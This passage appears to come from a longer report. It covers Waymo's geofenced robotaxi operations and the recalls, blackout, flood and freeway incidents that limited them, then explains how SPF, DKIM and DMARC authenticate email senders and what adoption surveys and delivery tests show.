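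Safety is also an argument for loosening limits quickly. Waymo's cars have about 3 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If they did equally well outside the service area, there would be about 3 extra injury crashes for every million miles that people drive there instead. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying an automated driver slightly better than people could prevent more harm than waiting for a much better one.

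The argument depends on the driver being better than people in the new places, which Waymo tries to establish before it opens them. A geofenced company can test a limited set of roads thoroughly, use what it learns to decide where to go next, and withdraw from conditions that cause trouble. Its good record then applies to the service that passengers receive. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

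Showing that a general driver is safe takes more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious-injury crashes is below Waymo's overall human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. If ten kinds of environment each required separate evidence, the total would be about 140 million miles. If results carried over from one environment to another, far fewer miles would be enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how much we can infer about one place from the record in another, which could not be settled with the data from Jang's four cities.

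Tesla's taxi service has also used geofences so far. It began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in part of Austin, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said it would reach several American cities by the end of that year (Carrier Management, 2025). Electrek reported that by May 2026 the service had roughly 44 cars in Austin and had expanded there from 20 to about 245 square miles. It had also opened in roughly 25 square miles of Houston and 30 to 35 of Dallas, but it still had to open in five more cities to meet its target for the first half of the year.

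Tesla's rides cost about $0.81 a mile, compared with $1.36 to $1.43 for Waymo. Tesla passengers waited more than 15 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes for Waymo, and most Tesla rides still had a safety driver. A safety driver lets a company try its software in more places, but a good crash record then reflects the driver's interventions as well as the software.

On current results, Waymo is well ahead in driverless service, and its service-area limits have not prevented rapid growth. This does not prove that a general driver is impossible or that city-by-city preparation will always be cheaper. Waymo's crash rate also cannot be compared with those of other driverless companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that these companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and do not volunteer driverless mileage as Waymo does. A low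 crash count from one of them could mean a safe driver or a small fleet.

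## Failures inside the permitted conditions: recalls and a blackout

Waymo's cars have also failed in ways that hardly affect their crash rates. Between September 2025 and November 2026, they blocked junctions during a power cut, drove into flood water, entered closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses. Each failure began where and when Waymo allowed its cars to drive.

### The San Francisco power cut

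On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a confirmation request before it crosses. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

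Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow trucks spent hours removing some of them. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

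Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. But they depended on only a few cars needing help at the same time, an assumption that failed in the blackout.

A calculation with invented figures shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 1,000 cars each send a request every 50 minutes, or 20 a minute in total, and none waits long. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 5 minutes, which would make 200 a minute if every car kept moving. The staff can still answer only 40, so the queue grows until just 200 cars are moving. The other 800 are stopped in the road, waiting about 20 minutes for each answer.

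To keep the whole fleet moving, the company would need 100 staff, or cars that sent requests a fifth as often. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, and began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews. Reducing requests is safe only if the cars handle dark junctions well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they did, although staff had confirmed some of them.

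The backlog may be only part of the explanation. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could have made the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

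Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback for one car, because other traffic can go around it, but hundreds of stopped cars can close streets. An average failure rate does not capture this difference. If each of 1,000 cars stalls at random once in 1,000 days, the city has about one stalled car a day. If they all stall together on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but on that day ambulances may not get through.

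Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to await advice, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3, where the system can rely on a person to take over, instead of level 4. California has since introduced standards for remote operations staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

Excluding blackouts from Waymo's operating domain would not solve the problem, because a car that is already carrying a passenger when the power fails still has to cross several dark junctions to get off the road. California also "loses power all the time," as Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told reporters.

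### Flood water in San Antonio

The empty Waymo car that drove on through flood water in April 2026 was swept into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and a crew recovered it days later, Electrek (2026) reported. Another Waymo car had been involved in a flood incident in the same city about two weeks earlier.

The car had already detected the water, so the software needed to stop the car in response. A better flood detector alone would not have been enough. NHTSA's recall report covers 3,791 vehicles.

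Waymo's weather controls and map changes let it decide whether a car should use a road before the car got there. A car kept off a road when flooding is likely does not have to judge the depth of the water. A fixed service boundary could not do this because it included the road whether it was dry or flooded. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could apply the new limits to every affected car at once.

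In May, after the new limits were introduced, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Either the April limits still let cars into some floods or Waymo did not trust the limits in such severe weather. Waymo has since resumed service in San Antonio and opened it to everyone there in October. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and no later filing seems to have announced one.

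### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has repeatedly restricted freeway driving in 2026 because its cars entered closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes the April and May incidents and the software that followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Freeway driving |
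|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricts it until it has improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts it again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software | It starts to return on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven more incidents occur in closed lanes | California bans it from November 11, and Waymo then halts it in every city |
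| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles | It remains suspended at the end of the month |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have removed the ramps from its map before the work began. It made its operational changes partly for this purpose. In the Bay Area, the cars had to interpret cones on the road. According to the recall report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better map addresses only some of these causes, because a crew can move cones at any time and an accident can close a lane without notice.

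The June software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Despite these changes, in early November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

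California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV considered the corrections Waymo had already made after the May incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for a decision. Waymo still serves ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

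Passengers have therefore lost a useful part of the service even though its outer boundary has not changed. Over a holiday weekend in May, for example, they could not take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway. A measure of coverage based only on the service map would not reflect this loss.

On the day it filed the new freeway recall, Waymo filed another concerning police who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. Hand signals are also hard to exclude by location, since an officer may start directing traffic at any junction, especially when its lights fail.

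### School buses and a software update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and wait until the signals end. Starting in September 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped correctly but drove off before the signals ended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the problem to a software release dated August 20.

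The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classed a car waiting for a bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The rules to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way were both reasonable, but they now conflicted in a situation where they had not before.

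The roads and buses were the same as before, so no limit on distribution shift would have caught this. The error bound described earlier applies to one fixed model. When a company changes the model, it needs a new estimate of the error rate, even if the inputs have not changed. A general test may not reveal the difference if the affected situation is rare.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and decided on December 2 to file a recall. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

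But most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate.

One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from the remote staff who serve as the car's fallback. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12 and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

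Austin's school district had proposed a simpler restriction, asking Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses usually pick up and drop off students. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the request in a letter to Waymo and asked whether the company had complied or planned to. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. while students were boarding, so at least some of Waymo's cars were still on the road at those times. Keeping them off would have prevented most encounters with loading buses, but passengers would have had no service during part of the morning commute.

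### People who obstruct the cars

People have also blocked driverless cars deliberately, as a protest or a prank, or to harass the passengers. Blocking one takes little skill, because a car that always stops for pedestrians will stop for anyone who stands in front of it. An operating domain for city streets has to permit pedestrians, and a gate can't detect from a person's position whether they intend to move on.

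A company could make its cars more willing to edge past people, but this would put ordinary pedestrians at risk. It could instead avoid streets where obstruction is common, though a few hostile people could then end the service for everyone who lives there. Remote staff and the police can deal with isolated cases, but a large protest could produce many requests for help at once, as the blackout did.

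### Failed limits or a working safety system

These cases can be read as evidence that the operating limits failed, because Waymo's cars behaved dangerously in conditions the company had approved. But Waymo also found the problem and withdrew from the conditions that caused it, which can be read as a safety system working. No authority could take every human driver off a city's flood-prone roads within a day, as Waymo did with its cars in April. There are no reports of injuries from the flood, freeway and school-bus incidents described here.

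There is a fairly strong case that the system worked in the flood recall. Waymo narrowed its operating limits on the day of the accident and stopped service in four cities when severe weather came in May. But the restriction came after at least two cars had encountered floods, and the next unexpected hazard may injure someone before Waymo can respond.

The freeway record is much less favourable. Suspending freeway driving prevents freeway incidents whether or not the software has improved, so the software has to be judged by what happens when the cars return. They entered closed lanes again after the April restrictions and after the May restrictions. In the autumn, Waymo was still offering freeway rides after eight incidents, and California was the first to order a halt.

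Narrowing the limits therefore stops a known failure from recurring without repairing its cause. Engineers can work on the cause in the meantime, and the narrower limits may be worth keeping permanently if they can't fix it. NHTSA also treated the freeway restriction as an interim measure, with a software remedy to follow. The safety of the arrangement depends heavily on how much evidence the company requires before it reopens a road.

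### What the cases cannot show about frequency

The recall reports count failures but not the times the cars handled the same situation correctly. The 12 citations Waymo's cars received in seven weeks would amount to 0.6% of encounters if the cars met 2,000 stopped school buses in that period, or 0.006% if they met 200,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. According to Bot Mutiny (2026), a website that reviewed the later inquiry, the regulator is keeping even the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one.

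The counts also depend on which violations are observed and reported. NHTSA opened its original investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, but this does not mean that the cars drove worse in Austin, where they may have met more buses or more of the buses may have had cameras.

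Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers raises a similar problem. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in January, so people break this rule too. But this was a single stop, which investigators examined because a Waymo car was involved, so it can't show how often people pass school buses.

It is also unclear whether the June software made freeway driving any safer. The table lists 13 entries into construction zones before it and 11 incidents in closed lanes after it, but Waymo's cars may have driven more freeway miles or met more closures in the autumn. The failures were also not independent. The 13 earlier entries all happened on three days, because cars running the same software met similar closures and made similar mistakes. They are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 13, which makes it even harder to estimate how often such days will occur.

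## How email sender authentication works and what it proves

A robotaxi company can survey its streets before its cars drive on them, but a mail server's operator can't know in advance who will send mail, because any computer on the internet can connect to the server and offer a message. A spam filter, usually a trained model that separates wanted mail from unwanted, therefore has to handle whatever anyone chooses to write.

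In basic email, the sending computer can use any domain name in the sender's address, as Kitterman (2014) explains in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*. If a forger copies a bank's notice and changes only one link, a filter that checks only the text has very little evidence that the message is forged.

Mail servers use three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to check which domain is responsible for a message. A domain is a name such as northbank.example. Its owner can publish short text records about it in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, and all three checks depend on these records.

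### One message through three checks

Suppose a bank called Northbank emails a payment notice to Daniel, a furniture company's bookkeeper. The message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address to return undeliverable mail, while Daniel sees the address in the "From" line. The two can differ, just as the return address on a paper envelope can differ from the letterhead inside.

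SPF compares the numerical internet address of the sending server with a list published by the domain in the envelope address. Northbank's record might be:

```
northbank.example  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mailer.example -all"
```

Daniel's mail server checks the terms from left to right and stops at the first match. The `ip4` term authorises the bank's own server. The `include` term authorises any server that passes the SPF check for mailer.example, a company that sends the bank's newsletters. The last term, `-all`, matches every other server and makes it fail. A domain owner who isn't sure the list is complete can end it with `~all` instead, which marks other servers as probably unauthorised. The payment notice comes from 192.0.2.10, so it passes.

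An SPF record is an allowlist of servers that may use a domain name, but SPF does not check the "From" line. A forger can pass SPF by putting his own domain in the envelope address and authorising his own server in that domain's SPF record, while still writing the bank's address in the "From" line that Daniel sees.

DKIM, which Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) define in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, adds a digital signature to the message:

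```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=northbank.example; s=notices;
  h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
```

The check works as follows:

1. The bank's server calculates a hash of the message body, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and stores it after `bh=`.
2. It calculates another hash from the header lines listed after `h=` and the signature line itself. It signs this hash with a private key and stores the result after `b=`.
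3. Daniel's mail server fetches the matching public key from the DNS, at notices._domainkey.northbank.example.
4. It recalculates both hashes and uses the public key to verify the signature.

If someone changes an account number in transit, the body no longer matches its hash, and if they also replace the hash, the signature no longer matches. The label after `s=` lets the bank use several keys, so it can give the newsletter company a separate key and later revoke it by publishing an empty one.

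A valid DKIM signature shows that the signed content has not changed and that the domain in the signature's `d=` tag accepts some responsibility for it. But that domain does not have to match the domain in the "From" line, so a forger can sign a message with his own domain's key and still display a bank's address.

DMARC closes this gap by linking the other two checks to the address the reader sees. The current standard is Herr and Levine (2026), *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. Northbank's record might be:

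```
_dmarc.northbank.example  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@northbank.example"
```

A message passes DMARC if it passes either SPF or DKIM with a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation, as alerts.northbank.example and northbank.example do. The owner of the "From" domain can instead require them to be identical.

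The `p` term tells other mail servers how the owner regards messages that fail:

- `none` expresses no preference.
- `quarantine` means that the owner considers them suspicious.
- `reject` means that the owner considers every failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid.

The `rua` term gives an address for regular summary reports on mail that uses the domain. An owner usually starts with `none` and reads these reports for a while, because they can reveal a forgotten server whose genuine mail would fail authentication.

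A domain's policy is only a request. Some legitimate forwarded mail fails the checks, so Herr and Levine forbid mail servers to refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is `reject`. Without other evidence, servers must treat the message as if the policy were `quarantine`. Herr and Levine also concede that this advice is unlikely to change what most servers do.

This version of DMARC appeared in May 2026 and replaced a 2015 version that had only informational status. The check is essentially the same, but the new version changes how a server works out which domains belong to one organisation. Two domains ending in .co.uk, for example, usually have different owners. Instead of relying on an outside list of such endings, a server now searches for DMARC records at successive levels of the domain name, with at most eight queries. The revision also drops an option to apply a policy to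 a chosen percentage of failing messages, because servers had usually applied it inaccurately unless the figure was 0 or 100. The 2014 SPF standard is still in use, and so is the DKIM standard from Crocker and colleagues, which has been updated four times.

### Four senders, one failure

Suppose Daniel receives four messages in one morning. The first is the bank's payment notice. The second is from a forger who displays the bank's address and wants Daniel to log in through a link. The third has the same text as the forger's message, but its sender has registered n0rthbank.example, with a zero in place of the "o". The fourth comes from the email account of Elena, a real customer of the furniture company. A thief has stolen her password and is asking Daniel to pay a refund into a new bank account.

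| Sender | Address Daniel sees | Domain that passes SPF and DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | notices@northbank.example | northbank.example | Pass |
| Forger | notices@northbank.example | quickpost.example | Fail |
| Lookalike | notices@n0rthbank.example | n0rthbank.example | Pass |
| Thief | elena@webmail.example | webmail.example | Pass |

The forger fails because his own domain, quickpost.example, does not match the "From" line. Putting the bank's domain in the envelope address would not help him, because his server is not on the bank's SPF list. He also can't sign the message as the bank, because he doesn't have its private key.

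Even this depends on the bank's DMARC record. If the bank had published a record with the policy `none`, the forged message would still fail the DMARC check, but the bank would not be asking Daniel's mail server to treat it as suspicious. If the bank had no DMARC record, the check would not apply to the message.

The other three senders correctly pass, including the fraudster, who owns n0rthbank.example. The checks establish that a domain's owner authorised the use of its name, but not what the sender intends. Herr and Levine state that a pass does not by itself make a message safe or desirable to deliver, and they leave lookalike domains outside the standard's scope.

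A fraudster can also impersonate a company without a lookalike domain, because the "From" line can include a display name, such as "Northbank Payments", in front of any address. DMARC checks only the domain in the address, so a message with that display name and a quickpost.example address can pass.

The thief's message passes because webmail.example handled it just as it would handle one from Elena. SPF links domains to servers and generally cannot link an address to a person. Kitterman leaves it to mail providers to stop one user from sending under another's address. Even a provider that does this well usually can't tell Elena from a thief who has her password.

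Elena could stop some of these messages by signing her mail with a personal key, using a system such as S/MIME. A thief with only her password could not produce the signature, though a thief at her unlocked computer could. S/MIME is common in some sectors, such as government, but Herr and Levine consider it a poor fit for general email, partly because distributing and managing the keys is difficult. Signing would not help with the lookalike domain, because its owner could sign mail too. To catch that message, a filter has to judge which names Daniel is likely to confuse, which it cannot look up in any published record.

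### How an unauthorised message can pass

The checks can also pass a message that the domain's owner did not authorise, for example because an SPF list covers too many servers. Northbank authorises every server that mailer.example authorises. If that company lets its other customers put northbank.example in the envelope address, their mail can pass as the bank's. Herr and Levine report that many owners have published extremely broad lists because enforcement was historically lax. In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic describe a record they published for a test, which authorised only one server and made every other server fail.

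A neglected subdomain is another weakness. Suppose Northbank once let a contractor manage promo.northbank.example, and an attacker gains control of its DNS records. The attacker can authorise a server to send mail for the subdomain, use the subdomain in the envelope address and put notices@northbank.example in the "From" line. The message passes because the default rule only requires both domains to belong to the same organisation. It would fail if the bank required the domains to be identical.

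Attackers can also try to prevent the check from applying. A message whose "From" line lists two addresses at different domains falls outside the standard's normal procedure, and a mail program might show Daniel only the bank's address. The standard allows servers to refuse such messages because most have proved abusive or unwanted.

All three checks also depend on the DNS. An attacker who can send false DNS answers can make an unauthorised message pass or a genuine one fail. DNS faults can have similar effects without an attacker. Hager and Petrlic found that such faults left correctly authenticated mail undelivered.

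### A lasting identity for each sender

The checks help a filter estimate a sender's intent, though they do not reveal it. Before authentication, a record of complaints against northbank.example was of limited use, because forgers could send mail under that name and damage it. A filter could keep records by server address instead, but Kitterman expects domain reputations to be more accurate because domains change less often than addresses. Under DMARC, a filter can attribute passing mail to the domain, and failing mail should not affect the domain's reputation.

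A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can help. Suppose a request to confirm payment details is 50 times as common in fraudulent messages as in honest ones, whoever the apparent sender is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fraud after reading the text = odds of fraud before reading it × 50

The odds before reading the text depend on which earlier messages the filter can compare the new one with.

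| Earlier messages used for comparison | Fraudulent share | Chance that the new message is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| All mail displaying the bank's address, including forgeries | 20% | 93% |
| Mail that passed DMARC for the bank's domain | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Mail that passed DMARC for newly registered domains | 50% | 98% |

Without authentication, the filter has to use the first row, and at 93% it would probably block the bank's own requests along with the forgeries. With authentication, it can deliver the bank's request and block the same words from n0rthbank.example, a new domain. It can do this without getting better at judging text, because it can rely partly on records about senders.

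Authentication lets the filter separate the mail system's broad input distribution into streams, some of them quite narrow. The distribution as a whole is no narrower, since anyone can still register a domain and write anything. But Northbank's mail, for example, may consist almost entirely of payment notices, statements and newsletters, in similar numbers each month. A sudden run of messages about lottery prizes would stand out in that stream, but not in the mail as a whole.

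Large mail services encourage senders to keep their mail predictable. In its guidelines as of July 2024, Google advised senders to use a different "From" address for each category of message and not to put promotions in sales receipts. It advised those who needed several server addresses to send only one type of message from each. It also recommended sending at a consistent rate and warned that sudden increases could lead to limits or hurt a sender's reputation. Google required senders to keep the share of their mail that users reported as spam below 0.3% and advised them to stay below 0.1%.

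This is looser than an ordinary allowlist. Google did not accept requests from email providers to approve their mail in advance, so the providers had to rely on their own conduct. A filter that accepted only domains with a good record would make inputs much more predictable, but Daniel would never receive a first message from a new supplier. Crocker and colleagues designed DKIM to let people keep writing to anyone without an introduction.

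Thieves also have a reason to hijack senders with good reputations. If a thief sent the request for payment details from inside Northbank's mail system, the filter in the example would give it a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent and deliver it. That estimate would be right on average, because only about one such message in 200 would be fraudulent, but wrong for the thief's message. Kitterman warns of the same problem with outbreaks of spam or viruses from trusted sources.

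### New domains and shared services

A new domain has no sending history for a filter to check. By the rule of three described earlier, a sender needs 1,000 messages without a spam report to show with 95% confidence that its report rate is below 0.3%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. This assumes that spam reports are independent of one another and that later mail resembles earlier mail. An honest newcomer may meet those conditions, but a fraudster can violate the second by sending 3,000 harmless newsletters before starting the fraud.

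Fraudsters can also use a domain briefly and abandon it before many reports arrive. A filter can limit the damage by accepting only a little mail from each new domain at first. Google advised large senders to start with a low volume of mail to interested recipients and increase it slowly. If a filter accepts only 200 messages from a domain on its first day, a fraudster needs 50 domains to deliver 10,000 messages that day. But the same limit applies to an honest shop that has just opened, so the filter may not accept all of its legitimate mail.

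Reputation is also less informative when many people share an identity. Suppose webmail.example has a million users and thieves control 1,000 of their accounts. If every account sends the same amount of mail, 0.1% of the provider's mail comes from thieves. That average greatly understates the risk from Elena's account, where every new message is the thief's. Blocking the whole domain would stop the thief but also cut off 999,000 honest users.

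A filter could keep a separate record for each address, but DMARC does not verify the part before the @ sign. Such a record is only as reliable as the provider's control over who uses each address. The record could also make matters worse in Elena's case, because her long history of honest messages to Daniel would count in the thief's favour. According to Google, a message was less likely to land in the spam folder if the recipient had saved the sender's address.

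A mailing company that serves several businesses can sign each one's mail with that business's own domain, so that a filter can track their records separately. But their mail may still leave from a shared server address, and Google warned that any sender's activity there affects the reputation of all the others. Google held mailing companies responsible for their customers' conduct and told them to remove spammers immediately.

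## What email authentication changed: surveys and delivery tests

DMARC records are public, so researchers can count how many domain owners ask mail servers to act on forged messages. It is much harder to measure whether the checks have reduced fraud, or how much genuine mail they stop.

### What domain owners ask for

Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, looked up the records of the 100,000 most popular internet domains every day from April to December 2025. They sorted the records by how much protection each would give if every mail server followed it. A record gives no protection if the policy for either the main domain or its subdomains is `none`. If only the main domain northbank.example were protected, for example, a forger could invent support.northbank.example and use that instead. The table shows the results for the first day.

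| What the owner asks servers to do with failing mail | Domains |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no valid record | 45,039 |
| Nothing, for the main domain or its subdomains | 28,133 |
| Act on only a percentage of messages | 983 |
| Treat all of it at least as suspicious | 11,163 |
| Refuse all of it | 14,682 |

About 55% of the domains had a valid record, but only 26% had policies that consistently called for servers to quarantine or refuse failing mail. The main policy was `reject` for 16.1% of the domains, but about 1,400 of those set a weaker policy for subdomains or applied the policy to only some messages, so counting main policies would overstate the protection.

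Nearly 90% of the domains changed nothing over the eight months. The share with a record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with the strongest settings, which refuse all failing mail and send reports to the owner, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. At that pace, half of the domains would not have the strongest settings for about another 14 years.

Owners who tightened their policies often did so in steps, from `none` to `quarantine` and then to `reject`. Others seem to have given up. For example, 159 domains went from no record to the strongest settings and back to no record. Länge and colleagues suspect that owners who withdrew a strict policy found it blocked too much genuine mail. But the researchers also counted a domain as having no record when their lookup failed, so some of these apparent reversals may be due to DNS faults.

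About 1% of the records were invalid. The most common mistake was a faulty reporting address, usually one missing the required "mailto:" prefix. Some owners separated the terms with commas instead of semicolons, and others misspelled the policy, as in "quarantinei". Owners who make such mistakes may wrongly believe their domains are protected, though some mail servers may accept records that the researchers' software treated as invalid.

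Faulty records matter less if their owners send little mail. *送信ドメイン認証結果の集計(DMARC)*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts monthly DMARC results at six telecommunications companies by message instead of by domain. The share of messages with a permanent error, a category that includes badly formatted records, fell from 3.58% in April 2021 to 0.19% in March 2026.

DMARC records are much rarer outside the most popular domains. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), a post on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, describes a scan of 280.3 million domains, of which 5.4% had one. The share of records with the policy `none` had fallen from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year, mainly because new adopters chose stricter policies. Existing owners seldom changed theirs. About 29,000 records still contained placeholder text such as "address@yourdomain.com".

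Many of the 280 million domains probably send no mail, but forgers can still use their names. The owners of these domains could publish a `reject` policy without losing any genuine messages.

### Compulsory authentication

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Kumaran, a product manager at Google, also announced stricter rules for bulk senders that would take effect in February 2024.

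Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM, a DMARC record, and a "From" domain that matches the SPF or DKIM domain. Google began by returning temporary errors for a small portion of failing mail and planned to start rejecting messages in April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. In November 2025 it tightened enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

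Microsoft introduced similar rules on May 5, 2025, for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says messages that break the rules go to the junk folder and that Microsoft may refuse them if the problem continues.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 rules worked as intended. Google reported a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a post by Valimail, which sells authentication services. If Google measured the 65% and the earlier 75% reduction the same way, and nothing else changed between the two rules, about 9% of the original unauthenticated mail remained.

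More domains also adopted DMARC. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), from another vendor, found valid records at 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026. The rules probably contributed, but adoption had already grown by about 30% in the year before Google's bulk rules took effect, according to the scan that APNIC describes. At that rate, 29.1% would grow to about 49% in two years, though popular domains may not follow the same trend as the internet as a whole.

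The rules also accept the policy `none`. Länge and colleagues saw 4,069 domains publish their first valid record, and for 63% of them the owner initially requested no action on some or all failing mail. Half of those records also had no reporting address, and such a record can still satisfy Google and Microsoft.

### Why fraud may not fall with unauthenticated mail

Unauthenticated mail can fall sharply while fraud stays the same. Suppose a mail service receives 100 unauthenticated messages a day, 80 honest and 20 fraudulent, and then makes authentication compulsory. The senders of 60 honest messages set it up, as do the senders of 15 fraudulent ones, who use their own domains. Unauthenticated mail falls by 75%, from 100 messages to 25, but all 20 fraudulent messages still arrive.

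The real effect was probably better than this. Kumaran says the 2022 rule helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages more precisely. But the 75% figure does not measure how many of the missing messages were fraudulent, or how many fraudsters switched to authenticated mail.

Email fraud continues. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for money, as the thief in Elena's account did. According to APNIC, the FBI received 21,489 complaints of this crime in 2023, with losses of $2.9 billion, or about $135,000 per complaint.

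*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*, by the anti-phishing industry coalition APWG, found that attempts to obtain wire transfers in this way rose by 136% from the previous quarter. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) found that they rose by another 88% that quarter, and that the average amount requested reached $61,732.

These figures make it hard to argue that the fall in unauthenticated mail brought a similar fall in fraud. They do not prove that compulsory authentication failed, because they cover only the attempts that the coalition's members observed, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules.

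### How much phishing passes the checks

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) studied mail from before the rules that had reached employees at thousands of organisations. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing messages passed DMARC, compared with 30.0% of the clean ones. A strict gate that admitted only messages passing DMARC would have blocked about 90% of this phishing, but also 70% of the clean mail.

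A mail server that accepted only messages that passed the checks would have stopped about 90% of this phishing, but it would also have refused 70% of the clean mail. Phishing's share of the accepted mail would have fallen to about a third of its previous level. As more honest senders authenticate their mail, such a server refuses fewer of them. But fraudsters can also authenticate theirs, so the share of phishing that passes today may be far higher than 10.4%.

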